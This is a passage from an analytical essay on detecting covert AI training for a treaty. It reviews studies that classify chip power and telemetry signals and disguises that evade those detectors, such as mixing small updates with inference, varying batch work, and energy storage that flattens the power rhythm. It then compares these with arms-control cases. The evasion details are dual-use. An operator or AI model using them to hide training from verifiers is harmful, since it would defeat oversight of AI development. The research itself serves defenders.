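The defender can also adjust the invented examples after deployment to resemble the incoming data. *Self-Tuning Self-Supervised Image Anomaly Detection* (2023) did this with unlabelled data and outperformed the methods it was compared with across 41 tasks. The method works because the incoming data already contain the real anomalies. To use it, a verifier would need permission to change the detector, and a single hidden training run would probably add too few records for the method to work with.

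### Held-out inventions and a second team

Without any real attacks, a defender has to run held-out-method tests on its own inventions. *Many tasks make light work* (2023) does this for medical scans, using several types of artificial abnormality. Trying every combination quickly becomes expensive. With N types of invention, T of them used for each training run, and the normal data divided into F parts, it takes

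F × N! / [T! × (N − T)!]

separate detectors. Six types, four used at a time, and five parts make 75.

This test can show when a detector has only memorised the invented disguises it trained on. If it catches 95% of those but 40% of the held-out ones, the verifier knows before signing that the detector generalises badly.

A good result is harder to interpret. A team might invent ten disguises and find that the detector catches each one when it is held out of training. Even if future disguises came at random from the same source, a detector that misses 26% of them would pass all ten tests about 5% of the time. An operator also wouldn't choose disguises at random. If the detector misses one disguise in ten and an operator can privately try 20 against a copy of it, the operator has an 88% chance of finding at least one that works.

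The attacks that one team invents tend to share assumptions the team hasn't noticed. Shiohara and Yamasaki's invented fakes all involved blending, so holding out one style of blending after another for testing wouldn't have shown them that their detector did poorly on faces made from scratch. They discovered this weakness by testing on a kind of fake their method didn't cover, which is possible only after someone has thought of that kind.

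Having another team choose the test attacks helps. In a 2019 malware competition, the organisers chose the attacks and kept them secret. The winning entrants, who describe their defence in *A Framework for Enhancing Deep Neural Networks Against Adversarial Malware* (2020), didn't know what the attacks were even after the organisers released the correct labels. The test could therefore include attacks the entrants wouldn't have thought of, though it was still limited to those the organisers could think of.

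Two teams that work separately can also estimate how many disguises both have missed. If one invents 20, the other invents 15, and 10 appear on both lists, a standard estimate of the total is 20 × 15 / 10 = 30. The teams have found 25 between them, which leaves about five. The estimate assumes that every disguise is equally easy to think of, but obvious ideas will appear on both lists and obscure ones on neither, so the true number is probably higher.

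For a treaty, the second team could come from the states that will be inspected, since their engineers know the hardware best. The same applies to exercises in which experts look for gaps in a whole inspection regime. But a government that already planned to cheat would have a strong reason to leave its best disguise off the list.

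## Detecting hidden AI training when the disguise is new

Between June and October 2026, three research teams measured how well a verifier could detect AI training that an operator had disguised. Their experiments resemble the treaty example more closely than any of the malware or image research does, because the detectors used physical signals and the attackers were trying to defeat them.

An agreement might need such a detector because the same chips can be used for training, which creates or changes a model, and for inference, which runs a finished model, for example to answer a customer's question. A limit on training powerful models would probably leave inference alone, since that is what customers pay for. *The Closing Window* (2026), an analysis of how governments could lose the ability to restrain AI, argues that monitoring should ideally distinguish training from inference without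 being too invasive, and that some small or narrow training runs should stay legal. States that didn't trust the monitoring could demand to see everything that runs on the chips. As a last resort, states could switch off their chips and let a rival's inspectors confirm it, but they would also lose the income from inference.

*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) warns that the distinction between training a model and using it could stop being a reliable boundary as models gain more from extra computation during use and as small adjustments to finished models become more powerful. *There is no need for mutually trusted chips* argues that knowing only how much of the computing goes to training is too coarse to stop covert development. Both objections are to the rule itself, so better detection wouldn't answer them.

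### What training leaves in a chip's power draw

A language model processes text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. In inference, the chip runs each token through the model in a forward pass. Training adds a backward pass, which calculates how each of the model's weights should change, and then an update that changes them. The backward pass takes about twice as much computation as the forward pass, so training needs about three times as much computation per token as inference. Rahman and Tajdari call this a fundamental constraint, because an operator can't train a model without the extra computation.

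The constraint is real, but a power meter doesn't count tokens. A chip that runs inference on three times as many tokens does just as much work. Energy per operation also varies a lot. Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?*, measured between 0.79 and 19.5 picojoules (trillionths of a joule) per operation on an Nvidia A100 chip, mostly depending on the number format. Even if the verifier has confirmed the format of the declared work, the range is 1.10 to 2.19. An operator can do the declared work at the cheap end of that range and spend the difference on hidden work. As a share of what the chip can do in the declared format, the energy reading allows hidden work of up to

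declared share × (2.19 − 1.10) / 0.51 + 0.26.

Here 0.51 is the lowest energy the researchers measured for a hidden operation, and 0.26 allows for uncertainty about the power the chip uses for everything else. In the worst case, when declared work fills 42% of the chip's capacity, the limit on hidden work is 0.90 + 0.26 = 1.16 of that capacity. (It can exceed 1 because hidden work can use a faster format.) Real schedules may never reach that limit, but in an experiment the researchers hid 0.41 of a chip's capacity in runs that used no more energy than honest ones. The limit drops to 0.059 only if the verifier can also re-run the declared work under known conditions and make assumptions about what the hidden work is. Total energy is therefore a poor feature to rely on alone, even though the physics behind it is sound.

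The weight update leaves a more useful trace. While the chip updates the weights, it is limited more by memory speed than by arithmetic, so its power draw dips briefly. Training requires these updates, so they are the closest thing to an invariant feature in this field. But an operator has some control over how long each update takes and what happens around it, so training doesn't have to produce a visible dip.

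Large training runs also use power in a regular pattern. Thousands of chips compute nearly in step, pause to exchange results, and compute again. At each pause, the power of an Nvidia H100 chip falls by about 80% within milliseconds, according to *EasyRider* (2026), which proposes a power supply that smooths these swings. Inference has no comparable pattern because requests arrive irregularly. Training efficiently on many chips produces the pattern, so an operator can change it by giving up some efficiency.

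### Twenty disguises in five rounds

Rahman and Tajdari used nine readings that Nvidia chips already report, including power, temperature and memory use, sampled once a second. They recorded 1,404 runs on nine chip models, totaling about 117 chip-hours. Of these runs, 867 were training, nearly half of them disguised. The rest were inference and other work such as cryptocurrency mining. Their classifier takes a vote among 400 decision trees. Over the whole collection, it was right 98.2% of the time, with a false-alarm rate of 3.06%, and it was at least 99% accurate on chip models missing from its training data.

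In each of five rounds, the researchers designed disguises to exploit the current classifier's weaknesses and then retrained the classifier on them. The five rounds produced 20 families of disguise. The table shows the share of disguised training that each of three versions of the classifier caught.

| Kind of disguise | Classifier from the round before | Classifier trained on other disguises | Classifier trained on this disguise too |
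|---|---|---|---|
| Changed level or timing of chip use | 6–96% | 59–100% | 100% |
| Less memory, or imitating other programs | 20–95% | 80–100% | 100% |
| Training mixed with inference | 48–57% | 87–100% | 100% |
| Combinations, on one chip | 83–100% | 98–100% | 100% |
| Training spread over several chips | 71–100% | 100% | 100% |
| Disguises by attackers who know the classifier | 6–100% | 43–87% | 100% |

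The third column gives the results of the held-out-method test. Detection averaged 95.2% over the 18 families whose designers had no access to the classifier's internals, and 92.2% over all 20. For the two families designed with that access, detection was 87.4% and 42.6%. Among the other 18, detection was lowest, at 59.1%, for a disguise that keeps the chip lightly loaded, so an operator without inside knowledge could have escaped detection about four times in ten.

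The held-out figures probably slightly overstate how well detection works on new disguises. The four multi-chip families are two pairs of close relatives, so holding one out still leaves a similar disguise in training. Tests on related image generators have the same weakness.

The second column matters more for a verifier who can't update the detector, because it shows how a finished classifier did against disguises that people invented after studying its weaknesses. Detection of the hardest disguise rose from 6% in the first round to 83% for single-chip training in the fourth, which suggests that training on many disguises helps against later ones. Then the attackers got access to the classifier's internals, and their best disguise escaped 94% of the time. The 43% in the next column comes from a classifier retrained on other disguises of the same kind. Nobody then designed a new disguise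 against the retrained classifier, so detection could fall below 43% if someone did.

Rahman and Tajdari call attackers with inside knowledge "a disaster scenario for governance", comparable to a developer stealing the classifier from the regulator. *Whitebox evasion is the baseline for GPU workload*, a response to their paper, argues that inside knowledge should be the normal assumption, because rival states would each insist on inspecting the detector before accepting it and so would not need to steal it. This seems right for a treaty, but less so for a cloud company monitoring its own customers. The response suggests publishing the method but keeping secret when and where the verifier takes measurements. That would help against disguises that depend on timing, but not against those that work all the time.

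The classifier would also raise many false alarms. A day has 2,880 windows of 30 seconds, so at a false-alarm rate of 3.06%, a chip doing no hidden training would trigger about 88 false alarms a day, and a site with 10,000 such chips about 880,000. A verifier would have to raise the threshold or combine many windows before reacting. Rahman and Tajdari don't report how well the classifier detects held-out disguises at a much lower false-alarm rate.

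### A probe on the power cable

The chip's own readings pass through software that the operator controls. Gargiulo and Kulp (2026), in *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, avoided that software by clamping a verifier's current probe around the power cable of one Nvidia H200 chip. The probe took about 10 million readings a second. They made 930 five-second recordings of ordinary work, covering 17 language models and 25 non-AI tasks, and 680 recordings of disguised training. Their classifier separated training, inference and non-AI work with 97% accuracy on models missing from its training data.

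They tested four disguises, training the classifier on three and scoring it on the fourth. The ranges below are 95% intervals that reflect differences between the 17 models.

| Disguise | Caught with no disguises in training | Caught with the other three in training |
|---|---|---|
| Weight update split into parts | 100% | 100% |
| Slowed training | 74–92% | 100% |
| Training mixed with inference | 80–100% | 99–100% |
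| Small updates mixed with inference | 30–74% | 48–88% |
| Small updates mixed with inference, after an added rule | 90–100% | 98–100% |

The fourth disguise trains only a small set of added weights, so each update is short, and the classifier's features average over the whole recording. (Rahman and Tajdari's hardest disguise was of the same kind. Gargiulo and Kulp misquote the average held-out accuracy of that study as 98.2%, which is the figure for the whole collection.)

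To catch it, Gargiulo and Kulp added a rule that searches for the dip in power during an update:

dip depth = 1 − (lowest 20-millisecond average of the current) / (median current).

If the median is 10 units and the lowest average is 3.2, the depth is 0.68, which is typical for this disguise. The rule changes a verdict from inference to training if the depth exceeds a threshold (0.32 in the held-out test) and most of the signal during the dip is at low frequencies. The second condition excludes dips caused by the chip going idle.

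The rule works well, but its success is weak evidence about disguises nobody has thought of yet. Gargiulo and Kulp designed it after they knew which disguise was escaping detection and why, and they applied it only to recordings of that disguise. They also set the threshold so that the rule added no false alarms on their own recordings. When they set the threshold on some recordings and checked it on others, the rule did add false alarms, raising the rate by 2.5 percentage points in one setting. The rule does show that the probe had already recorded the evidence and the classifier had failed to use it, as happened with feature B in the toy detector.

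In November, Kimpson (2026) ran a more demanding test in *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, applying two classifiers that Gargiulo and Kulp had published to new recordings from the same type of chip. The recordings included a disguise that neither classifier had trained on, in which training and inference run as separate programs on the same chip. The classifier trained without disguises missed every window of the hardest run with this disguise. The one trained on all four earlier disguises detected that run, but it also flagged 100% of windows in which the chip was only reading users' prompts, a normal part of inference. Kimpson used a much smaller model and different recording equipment, so the failures are not all due to the new disguise, but a treaty verifier would face similar differences.

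### The rhythm of a whole data centre

Putting a probe on every chip would be laborious, and operators might refuse. A single meter on the building's power supply is simpler, but it measures only the total power used by everything inside. In *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power*, Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026) studied whether a verifier could still detect the rhythm of a large training run in such a meter's readings. They used simulated power records because companies don't share measurements of whole facilities.

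A test for one fixed frequency is not enough, since a real run speeds up and slows down as chips overheat or network links clog. Their detector follows the rhythm instead. It cuts five minutes of readings into overlapping 16-second frames. For each frame it measures how strongly power swings at each of 23 frequencies between 0.3 and 1.7 cycles a second, and takes the logarithm of that strength relative to the frame's median. This number is the contrast. The detector then finds the path through the frames, one frequency per frame, with the highest score:

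score = (sum of the contrasts along the path − number of frequency steps the path moves) / (number of frames).

Suppose, with invented numbers, that there are three frames and the rhythm moves up one step after the first. A path that follows the rhythm has contrasts of 2.0, 2.1 and 1.9 and a penalty of 1 for the step, so its score is (6.0 − 1)/3 = 1.67. A path that stays put has contrasts of 2.0, 0.3 and 0.2, so its score is 0.83. In random noise, no path has a long run of high contrasts. In the simulations, a threshold of about 0.91 limited false alarms to 1% of windows.

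When the operator did not try to hide the training, the detector caught at least 96% of training windows, however much the rhythm varied. A simpler test for a fixed frequency caught 98% when the rhythm was steady and 23% when it varied moderately. The meter needs to take only two readings a second, each averaged over no more than half a second.

The researchers then tried eight disguises, mostly changes to the timing or shape of the power swings, at a total of 46 settings. The detector caught at least 95% of windows at 43 of those settings. The main exception was a disguise that varied the amount of work in each training step. Its first version hid 55% of windows, and a second version, designed afterwards, hid 73%.

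A large training run lasts for weeks, though, so the verifier gets many chances to detect it. Kimpson and colleagues compare each window's score with those of 5,000 innocent windows to get a p-value, p, and convert it to 1/(2√p). They multiply the results over the day and raise an alarm when the product passes 1,000. A window stranger than all 5,000 innocent ones has a p-value of 0.0002 and contributes a factor of 35, so two such windows are enough. An ordinary window usually contributes a factor below 1. If innocent windows are independent, the chance of a false alarm stays below 0.1% however long the verifier watches.

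With this method the detector caught every run that used the first version within six hours, and 87% of runs that used the second within a day. Windows from one run share the same rhythm, and the second version hides some rhythms far better than others, so the chances of detection in each window aren't independent. If they were, a 27% chance in each of a day's 288 windows would catch practically every run. Watching longer would not have helped with 25 of the 200 simulated runs, because their evidence didn't build up. The 87% is an average over rhythms chosen at random. An operator who knew the detector would choose a rhythm that hides well, so the share caught could be considerably lower.

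Another weakness is that the detector identifies a schedule rather than training itself. In a separate test, even classifiers that used more features mistook innocent loads with a similar cycle, such as a steady pulse of inference requests, for training in at least 97% of cases. An operator doing permitted work of this kind could therefore be wrongly suspected, and an operator hiding training could claim that the load came from such work.

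### Learning only what the operator declared

All of these detectors depend on assumptions about what training looks like. Kimpson instead tested a detector on one H200 chip that learned only from recordings of declared work (processing prompts, generating answers and sitting idle) and flags anything else. This approach is more practical for detecting hidden training than for monitoring an ordinary network, because the rules can require an operator to declare every kind of work.

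It flagged at least 99.9% of training windows under each of five kinds of disguise, although its own training data contained no examples of AI training. It also caught all 188 episodes of training that Kimpson had hidden within a day's inference, with a median delay of three seconds, and raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours of declared work. These are the best results so far against new disguises. But the disguises were not designed to defeat this detector, and they did not include small updates mixed with inference, which reduced detection most in the other chip-level studies.

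The detector's weak point is the recordings of permitted work. When training made up about 5% of the recordings used to set the threshold, the detector missed one kind of disguised training completely and raised no extra false alarms. It still caught over 99% of undisguised training, so a simple check with a known training run would not have revealed the problem. An honest mistake can do similar harm. The detector missed all 188 episodes when idle time was left out of the examples but included when setting the threshold. The verifier would have to supervise the recording closely and test the detector with hidden training that resembles permitted work as much as possible.

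### The price of hiding

Kimpson and colleagues also measured what the best disguises cost the operator. Varying the work in each training step didn't slow their chip down, but it made the training less effective. A standard model of training says that a step using B batches of data makes a fraction

B / (B + N)

of the greatest possible progress, where N measures how noisy the data are. They estimated N at about 14. A step with 8 batches then makes 36% of the possible progress, and a step with 64 makes 82%. That is eight times the work for 2.3 times the progress, so uneven steps waste computation.

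In test runs, the first version of the disguise needed 267% more computation than honest training to reach the same result. The second version, which hid more, needed 93% more computation, or 81% after the researchers adjusted the training settings. Gargiulo and Kulp found that their four disguises cut training speed by 28% to 69%, so training would take 1.4 to 3.3 times as long.

The extra computation needed to hide training may matter more than the detection rate. A careful operator will use only a disguise that works, whatever the average detection rate, but the extra computation makes the violation smaller even if the detector never raises an alarm. If hiding takes 93% more computation, an operator with a fixed number of chips and a fixed deadline gets only 52% as much useful training. If it takes 267% more, the operator gets 27%.

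An operator who won't accept a smaller run has to train for longer, which gives other detection methods more time to work. Suppose informants and other sources have a 2% chance each day of exposing a hidden run. A 100-day run then has a 13% chance of escaping detection. If the run needs 93% more computation on the same chips, it takes 193 days and that chance falls to 2%.

However, researchers can measure the overhead, like the detection rate, only for disguises they have thought of, and one they haven't thought of may work with less overhead. The figures of 93% and 267% also come from a model with 30 million parameters, which is tiny by current standards. The formula predicts that the first version's overhead falls from 184% to 53% as N rises from 8 to 128, so the overhead for a large model could be quite different.

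Energy storage may already offer a way to hide the rhythm without slowing training. *EasyRider* describes storage in each rack of chips that spreads sudden changes in power over thirty seconds or more, so the power drawn from the grid changes only gradually. A meter on the grid side of the storage would not detect a one-second rhythm. Operators have a lawful reason to install such equipment, and *Source Side Mitigation of AI Datacenter Power Fluctuations* (2026) reports that requirements for connecting to the grid may limit the swings directly. Kimpson and colleagues did not simulate storage large enough to flatten the load. They note that it would cost the operator money but would not slow training, and suggest putting the meter between the storage and the chips, or on the storage itself. If a treaty fixed the meter's position before such equipment became common, inspectors could lose the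 signal even if nobody cheated.

High costs also deter only actors who are sensitive to them. *Whitebox evasion is the baseline for GPU workload* points out that actors with non-economic motives can pay more and wait longer. Rahman and Tajdari argue that hiding makes no economic sense at the scale of the largest training runs. That is plausible for a company competing on cost, but a government might accept a run that takes three times as long.

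### How far defenders have the advantage

Rahman and Tajdari conclude that defenders are "structurally favored", especially when training uses many chips. They have some grounds for this, because training has to do things that inference doesn't, a long run gives the verifier thousands of chances to detect it, and their classifier detected every disguise once trained on it. Training was also easier to detect when spread over several chips, because the chips have to exchange data.

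That advantage depends partly on updating the detector last. In every round, the researchers had full, correctly labelled examples of the new disguise before they retrained. A verifier with a fixed detector would get the results in the table's second column.

The result also assumes that the sensor readings haven't been faked. Rahman and Tajdari's method needs chips that protect their readings from tampering, sign them, and prove that the monitoring software is genuine. A follow-up project on the funding site Manifund, *Adversarially robust workload classification using hardware sensors*, acknowledges that weaknesses in today's software could let an operator fake the readings, and switches to separate hardware sensors. *Timing and Memory Telemetry on GPUs for AI Governance* (Monfared, Ganji and colleagues, 2026) looks for signals that stay informative when the verifier can't trust the chip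 or the computer around it. An external probe avoids faked readings, but it has to be guarded.

None of the studies measured a training run of the size a treaty would regulate. The telemetry experiments used at most eight chips, the cable probe monitored one, and the study of whole data centres was a simulation whose model of inference nobody has checked against real measurements. More chips should make the rhythm stronger, so the results could improve with scale. But a large commercial site runs a much wider mix of permitted work than any of these tests included, which would tend to produce more false alarms.

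The researchers also invented all the disguises themselves. Rahman and Tajdari made theirs only through changes in a standard programming framework. They did not test attackers who rewrite the low-level code that controls the chip, which is where a state with its own chip engineers would start. These experiments are therefore good evidence that many fairly obvious disguises fail, but we can infer little from them about the best disguise a government could build.

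Finally, a detector can monitor only the chips it is connected to. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026) estimates that a site with 10,000 H100 chips draws about 10 megawatts. It cites an estimate that 335 to 1,325 data centres worldwide are above that size, which is probably an undercount. Many cryptocurrency mines also have similar loads. A steady 10-megawatt load is therefore not enough to identify an AI site. Finding one through its power use also requires help from the local electricity company, and a government hiding the site could forbid the company to help. If disguising a training run at a declared site nearly doubles the run's cost, building a secret site may be cheaper.

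## How arms-control treaties met concealment methods they had not foreseen

Governments have already had to deal with cheating that their inspection rules did not cover, including secret sites. The history of nuclear and chemical arms control shows how long it takes to fix such rules when rival governments have to agree on the changes, which no experiment with a classifier can measure. But this history can't show how often a detector will miss a new concealment method, because the known cases are few and nobody can count the undiscovered ones.

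### A nuclear test in a cavity

In the summer of 1958, scientists from the West and the Soviet bloc met in Geneva to work out how to verify a ban on nuclear tests. They recommended a network of 160 to 170 land posts and about ten ships, according to Scoville's *Policing a Nuclear Test Ban*, which the CIA later declassified. The experts expected the network to identify at least 90% of ground tremors as strong as those from a five-kiloton explosion (equivalent to 5,000 tons of TNT). Inspectors would visit the sites of tremors it could not identify.

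The experts had very little data. The United States had carried out the only fully contained underground nuclear test, the 1.7-kiloton Rainier explosion, the year before. The experts assumed that a country that cheated would set off a bomb in much the same way, in close contact with the rock, and that the strength of the tremor would therefore indicate its size.

The conference did discuss some forms of deliberate evasion, although *Seismological Methods for Monitoring a CTBT* (Richards and Zavales, 1996) reports that critics such as the physicist Edward Teller complained it never had. Western delegates refused to rely on existing earthquake stations because the host country could falsify a record by switching a few wires, and the conference also considered whether shielding could suppress a bomb's radio signal. But nobody seems to have asked whether a country testing in secret could weaken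 the tremor at its source.

Albert Latter and colleagues at RAND, an American research institute, raised that possibility within about seven months. In cavity decoupling, a bomb explodes in an underground cavity large enough that the surrounding rock springs back instead of cracking, and most of the energy goes into raising the pressure of the gas inside. The decoupling factor is the bomb's real yield divided by the yield estimated from its tremor. The group predicted a factor of about 300, so a 300-kiloton explosion could look like a one-kiloton one.

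A panel advising the White House was more cautious. In March 1959, *Memorandum From Berkner to Killian* reported its view that a country that cheated could reduce the signal by a factor of ten or more, and that only experiments could show how much more. The panel had reason to doubt the theory, which predicted ground shocks about 30 times weaker than explosions in the air had produced. But one of the 1958 Nevada tests had given a signal ten times weaker than another of about the same yield, although nobody had tried to weaken it.

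The Soviet delegation was outraged and asked why a country that wanted an agreement would spend money on ways to get around it. A treaty verifier who pays engineers to invent concealment methods will probably face the same accusation.

Experiments with chemical explosives soon confirmed the principle. *Concealment of Underground Explosions* (Latter, 1960) reports that a charge in a salt cavity gave a signal about 120 times weaker than the same charge packed into salt. Latter kept a factor of 300 as his best estimate for the treaty network, because that factor compared a salt cavity with a bomb packed into Nevada's volcanic rock.

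The first good nuclear measurement of how much a cavity muffles an explosion came in 1966, when the United States fired the 0.38-kiloton Sterling test in a cavity that an earlier explosion had left in salt. According to the National Research Council's *The Comprehensive Nuclear Test Ban Treaty* (2012), scientists had calculated that the cavity would weaken the seismic signal by a factor of about 125, but they measured about 72. The 380-ton explosion therefore looked like one of roughly 5 tons. It is fairer to compare the result with the calculated 125 than with the prediction of 300, which was about four times the measured value. *Sterling revisited*, a later re-examination of the records, found that the original analysts had also misjudged the signal's frequencies because they hadn't properly allowed for noise.

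Predictions for larger explosions were less accurate. In 1976, the Soviet Union fired a bomb of 8 to 10 kilotons in a cavity too small to muffle it fully. Computer models fitted to Sterling predict that the cavity would reduce the signal by a factor of 50 to 65, but distant stations measured a factor of 12 to 15. Results from one explosion may not carry over to a different one, so someone planning to cheat has a problem much like the detector's.

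### What governments did about decoupling

Governments at first banned nuclear tests only in the atmosphere, space and the sea. The 1963 treaty allowed underground tests, partly because a ban on them seemed impossible to verify with seismology. Over the next three decades, six countries carried out more than 1,500 underground tests.

Some of the pessimism was mistaken. In 1959, the Air Force seismologist Carl Romney told Congress that each year 100 to 500 earthquakes in the Soviet Union and China would be indistinguishable from five-kiloton explosions. Richards and Zavales write that by the early 1970s the true number had turned out to be about zero. The overestimate had helped to make a full ban look impossible.

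The warning also led to more funding for seismology. Basic seismology in the United States had been getting about $0.7 million a year from the national government. Berkner's panel proposed annual budgets of about $18 million, and the government provided them. One result was a worldwide network of about 125 standard stations. Richards and Zavales judge that by the late 1960s monitoring had reached the standard the United States had wanted in 1963, although nobody built the Geneva network.

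The 2012 assessment by the National Research Council, part of the US National Academies, worked out what a state could still hide. It assumed that a cheat would accept at most a 10% chance of detection. For geologically stable regions, it used the formula

magnitude = 4.45 + log₁₀(yield in kilotons).

The treaty's own network has about a 10% chance of detecting a magnitude 3.0 event in Asia, Europe, North Africa or North America. An explosion of that magnitude has a yield of 10^(−1.45) kilotons, or about 35 tons, if the bomb is in close contact with rock. Multiplying this yield by the decoupling factor gives the largest yield that a cavity could hide at the same risk of detection. The table rounds the results as the Council does.

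| Stations used | No cavity | Cavity in salt (factor 70) | Cavity in hard rock (factor 20–40) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Treaty network, from a distance | 40 tons | 2,500 tons | 700–1,400 tons |
| Open networks within about 1,600 km | 6 tons | 400 tons | 100–200 tons |

The Council warns against treating these as practical limits. Nobody has achieved a factor of 70 with an explosion as large as a kiloton, and nobody is known to have tried a nuclear test in a hard-rock cavity. The Council concludes that a state testing secretly in these four regions would have to stay below one kiloton, and below a few hundred tons at well-monitored sites. Repeated tests add to the risk, since a state with a 90% chance of hiding each test has only a 73% chance of hiding three. Tests below a ton are practically impossible to detect from a distance, but the Council couldn't identify any significant advantage a state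 would gain from them.

Most of the difference between the two rows comes from seismic stations closer to the explosion. Many of these stations belong to networks outside the treaty, so scientists could add them without amending it.

Better instruments also ruled out some older disguises. One proposal was to imitate an earthquake with a series of explosions. This might have fooled analysts who compared waves at only two periods, but it doesn't work against instruments that record a broad range of periods. Besides very small tests, the Council took only two methods seriously in 2012: decoupling and hiding a test among mine blasts. Its previous report, ten years earlier, had already discussed both.

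Analysts anticipated decoupling before any known attempt to cheat with it, but there may now have been one. In February 2026, the United States accused China of using decoupling to hide a nuclear test on 22 June 2020 (Liang 2026, *U.S. Accuses China of Nuclear Test, Preparations*). China calls the accusation groundless. Floyd (2026), who heads the test-ban organisation, said its network had recorded two very small events 12 seconds apart, far below the roughly 500 tons at which it can identify a test. Norwegian seismologists could neither confirm nor refute the claim, and CSIS's *Satellite Imagery Analysis of China's Alleged 2020 Nuclear Test at Lop Nur* found no sign of a test.

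An American official put the magnitude at about 2.75. By the Council's formula, that would mean an explosion of about 20 tons without a cavity, or 400 to 800 tons inside one, using the factors it assumes for hard rock. A hidden test is therefore physically possible, but a small earthquake could also explain the readings. The treaty provides further ways to investigate small events, but they can't be used until the treaty enters into force.

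In 2012, the Council recommended new experiments on decoupling. In the autumn of 2026, 67 years after Latter's prediction, the United States used conventional explosives to imitate a decoupled test (Trevithick 2026, *U.S. Mimics "Decoupled" Nuclear Detonation By Blowing Up A Tunnel Conventionally*).

### Enrichment that inspectors weren't looking for

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) checks that states without nuclear weapons don't use their nuclear material to make them. Until the 1990s, this was mostly accounting. A state declared what material it had and where, and inspectors checked that none was missing. The method assumed that a cheating state would take material from a declared site. In November 1990, inspectors checked Iraq's declared reactor fuel and found that none was missing.

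Iraq had built a parallel programme that it never declared. Natural uranium is mostly uranium-238, and a bomb needs a much higher share of the lighter uranium-235. One of Iraq's methods, electromagnetic separation, uses magnets to bend a beam of uranium atoms, and the lighter ones bend more. The United States had enriched uranium this way for the Hiroshima bomb, then largely abandoned the method because others were much more efficient. Western analysts looking for secret enrichment therefore paid more attention to other equipment. Although the technique was almost fifty years old, it was new to the people trying to detect it. Iraq did some of the research at Tuwaitha, a nuclear centre that the inspectors visited regularly, but in buildings that weren't part of their rounds.

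The programme came to light only after Iraq's defeat in 1991, when UN Security Council Resolution 687 gave inspectors far wider access than the ordinary rules did. A defector described the electromagnetic enrichment work. In June, inspectors photographed trucks carrying the equipment away while Iraqi guards fired warning shots, and Iraq admitted the programme in July. Iraq had enriched only small amounts of uranium by then, but routine inspections would probably have kept missing the programme.

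The IAEA's main technical answer was environmental sampling. Inspectors wipe surfaces with clean cloths, and laboratories search the dust for particles of uranium or plutonium. A uranium particle a thousandth of a millimetre wide contains roughly 10 billion uranium atoms. About 70 million of these are uranium-235 in natural uranium, compared with about 2 billion in uranium enriched to 20%, and a laboratory can easily measure the difference.

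Every method of enriching uranium changes the ratio of its isotopes, so sampling dust can expose a method that nobody has thought of. The changed ratio is about as close as arms control gets to an invariant feature. A state can still try to contain or remove the dust, but that is hard to do completely. In 2003, Iran renovated a workshop in Tehran before letting inspectors take samples, and the inspectors still found particles of enriched uranium.

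A particle of enriched uranium doesn't show who enriched it or where, so even excellent physical evidence can lead to a false accusation. The IAEA later concluded that most of the highly enriched particles found in Iran had probably arrived on second-hand equipment from abroad.

Sampling also depends on access. The IAEA began introducing it at declared sites in 1995 under its existing rights. Sampling elsewhere required new legal authority, so in May 1997 the agency's board offered states the Model Additional Protocol. A state that accepts it has to report much more, including uranium mines, enrichment research and the manufacture of certain equipment. Inspectors can visit more places, usually with 24 hours' notice, and take samples there. The equipment list includes electromagnetic separators, which closes the gap Iraq used, and sampling could catch methods missing from the list.

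The Protocol binds only states that agree to it. More than 140 have brought it into force, but Iran applied it only from 2003 to 2006 and from 2016 to 2021, and never ratified it. A state can also refuse access when inspectors have evidence against it. In 1992, IAEA samples suggested that North Korea had separated plutonium more often than it had declared. When the agency asked to inspect two further sites in 1993, North Korea refused and announced that it was leaving the non-proliferation treaty.

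### Nerve agents that weren't on the list

The Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 1997, bans any toxic chemical unless someone has it for a permitted purpose, such as medicine or industry, in a type and quantity that fit that purpose. The inspection rules are narrower. States must declare specified activities with the toxic chemicals and ingredients named in three lists, called schedules, and the OPCW inspects the sites. Routine inspections therefore rely heavily on negotiators having known which chemicals were most worth checking.

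The Chemical Weapons Convention's schedules left out a group of nerve agents now known as Novichoks. Vil Mirzayanov, a chemist who had worked in the Soviet programme, revealed the agents' existence in 1992, before the Convention opened for signature, and published chemical structures in 2008. The schedules stayed the same. In 2013, the OPCW's scientific advisers still said they had too little information to comment on whether the agents existed. Governments may also have hesitated because listing a new nerve agent reveals that it works.

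An attack finally forced a change. In March 2018, someone poisoned the former Russian intelligence officer Sergei Skripal and his daughter in the English city of Salisbury. British scientists identified a Novichok, and the OPCW confirmed their finding. Britain blamed Russia, which denies responsibility. The attack broke the Convention even though the agent was not on the schedules, because the Convention bans using any toxic chemical as a weapon. The ban also covers chlorine, an unscheduled industrial chemical that OPCW investigators found had been used as a weapon in Syria.

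The United States, Canada and the Netherlands proposed additions to the schedules later in 2018, and Russia made its own proposal. In November 2019, the member states adopted two decisions that changed the schedules for the first time. The changes took effect on 7 June 2020. The additions include whole families of related chemicals, so making a small change to a known agent won't necessarily put it outside the schedules.

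The Russian opposition politician Alexei Navalny fell ill on 20 August 2020, less than eleven weeks after new nerve-agent entries in the Chemical Weapons Convention's schedules took effect. The OPCW found signs in his samples of a nerve agent that resembled the newly listed ones but was not on the schedules. Malware signatures can likewise miss a new variant of a known family. The laboratories could still identify the nerve agent, and the convention still banned its use as a weapon.

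A ban based on a chemical's intended use doesn't need updating for each new chemical, but it gives inspectors very little help in deciding where to look. They can't monitor every factory that makes toxic chemicals.

### What each repair depended on

| Case | Main requirement for the repair | Time taken |
|---|---|---|
| Decoupled nuclear tests | Physics: more sensitive seismic monitoring | About 10 years from the prediction to the standard the US had wanted; research continues |
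| Iraq's enrichment | Access: samples from more places | 4 years from discovery to first sampling measures, 6 to the Protocol; some states remain outside |
| Novichok agents | Legal wording: new entries on a list | 27 months from the Salisbury attack, 28 years from the first public warning |

Changing the list was the quickest repair once governments had decided to act, but also the narrowest. Most of the delay came before that decision. A public warning from someone who had worked on the agents achieved very little for 26 years, until an attack led to an amendment just over two years later. Iraq's programme likewise led to new rules only after its discovery.

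Decoupling is the encouraging case, because analysts described the method early and governments paid for research into it. Governments could also improve detection without the suspected country's permission, since seismic waves cross borders. But the early warning helped to delay a full test ban by decades.

A verifier looking for hidden AI training would probably be in a position more like the IAEA's. The most useful power signals come from inside the data centre, so new sensors would require access, which the governments most likely to cheat would have the strongest reasons to refuse. A treaty could at least make a new disguise a violation from its first use by banning the training itself and not a list of ways to hide it.

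### Where the comparison with AI breaks down

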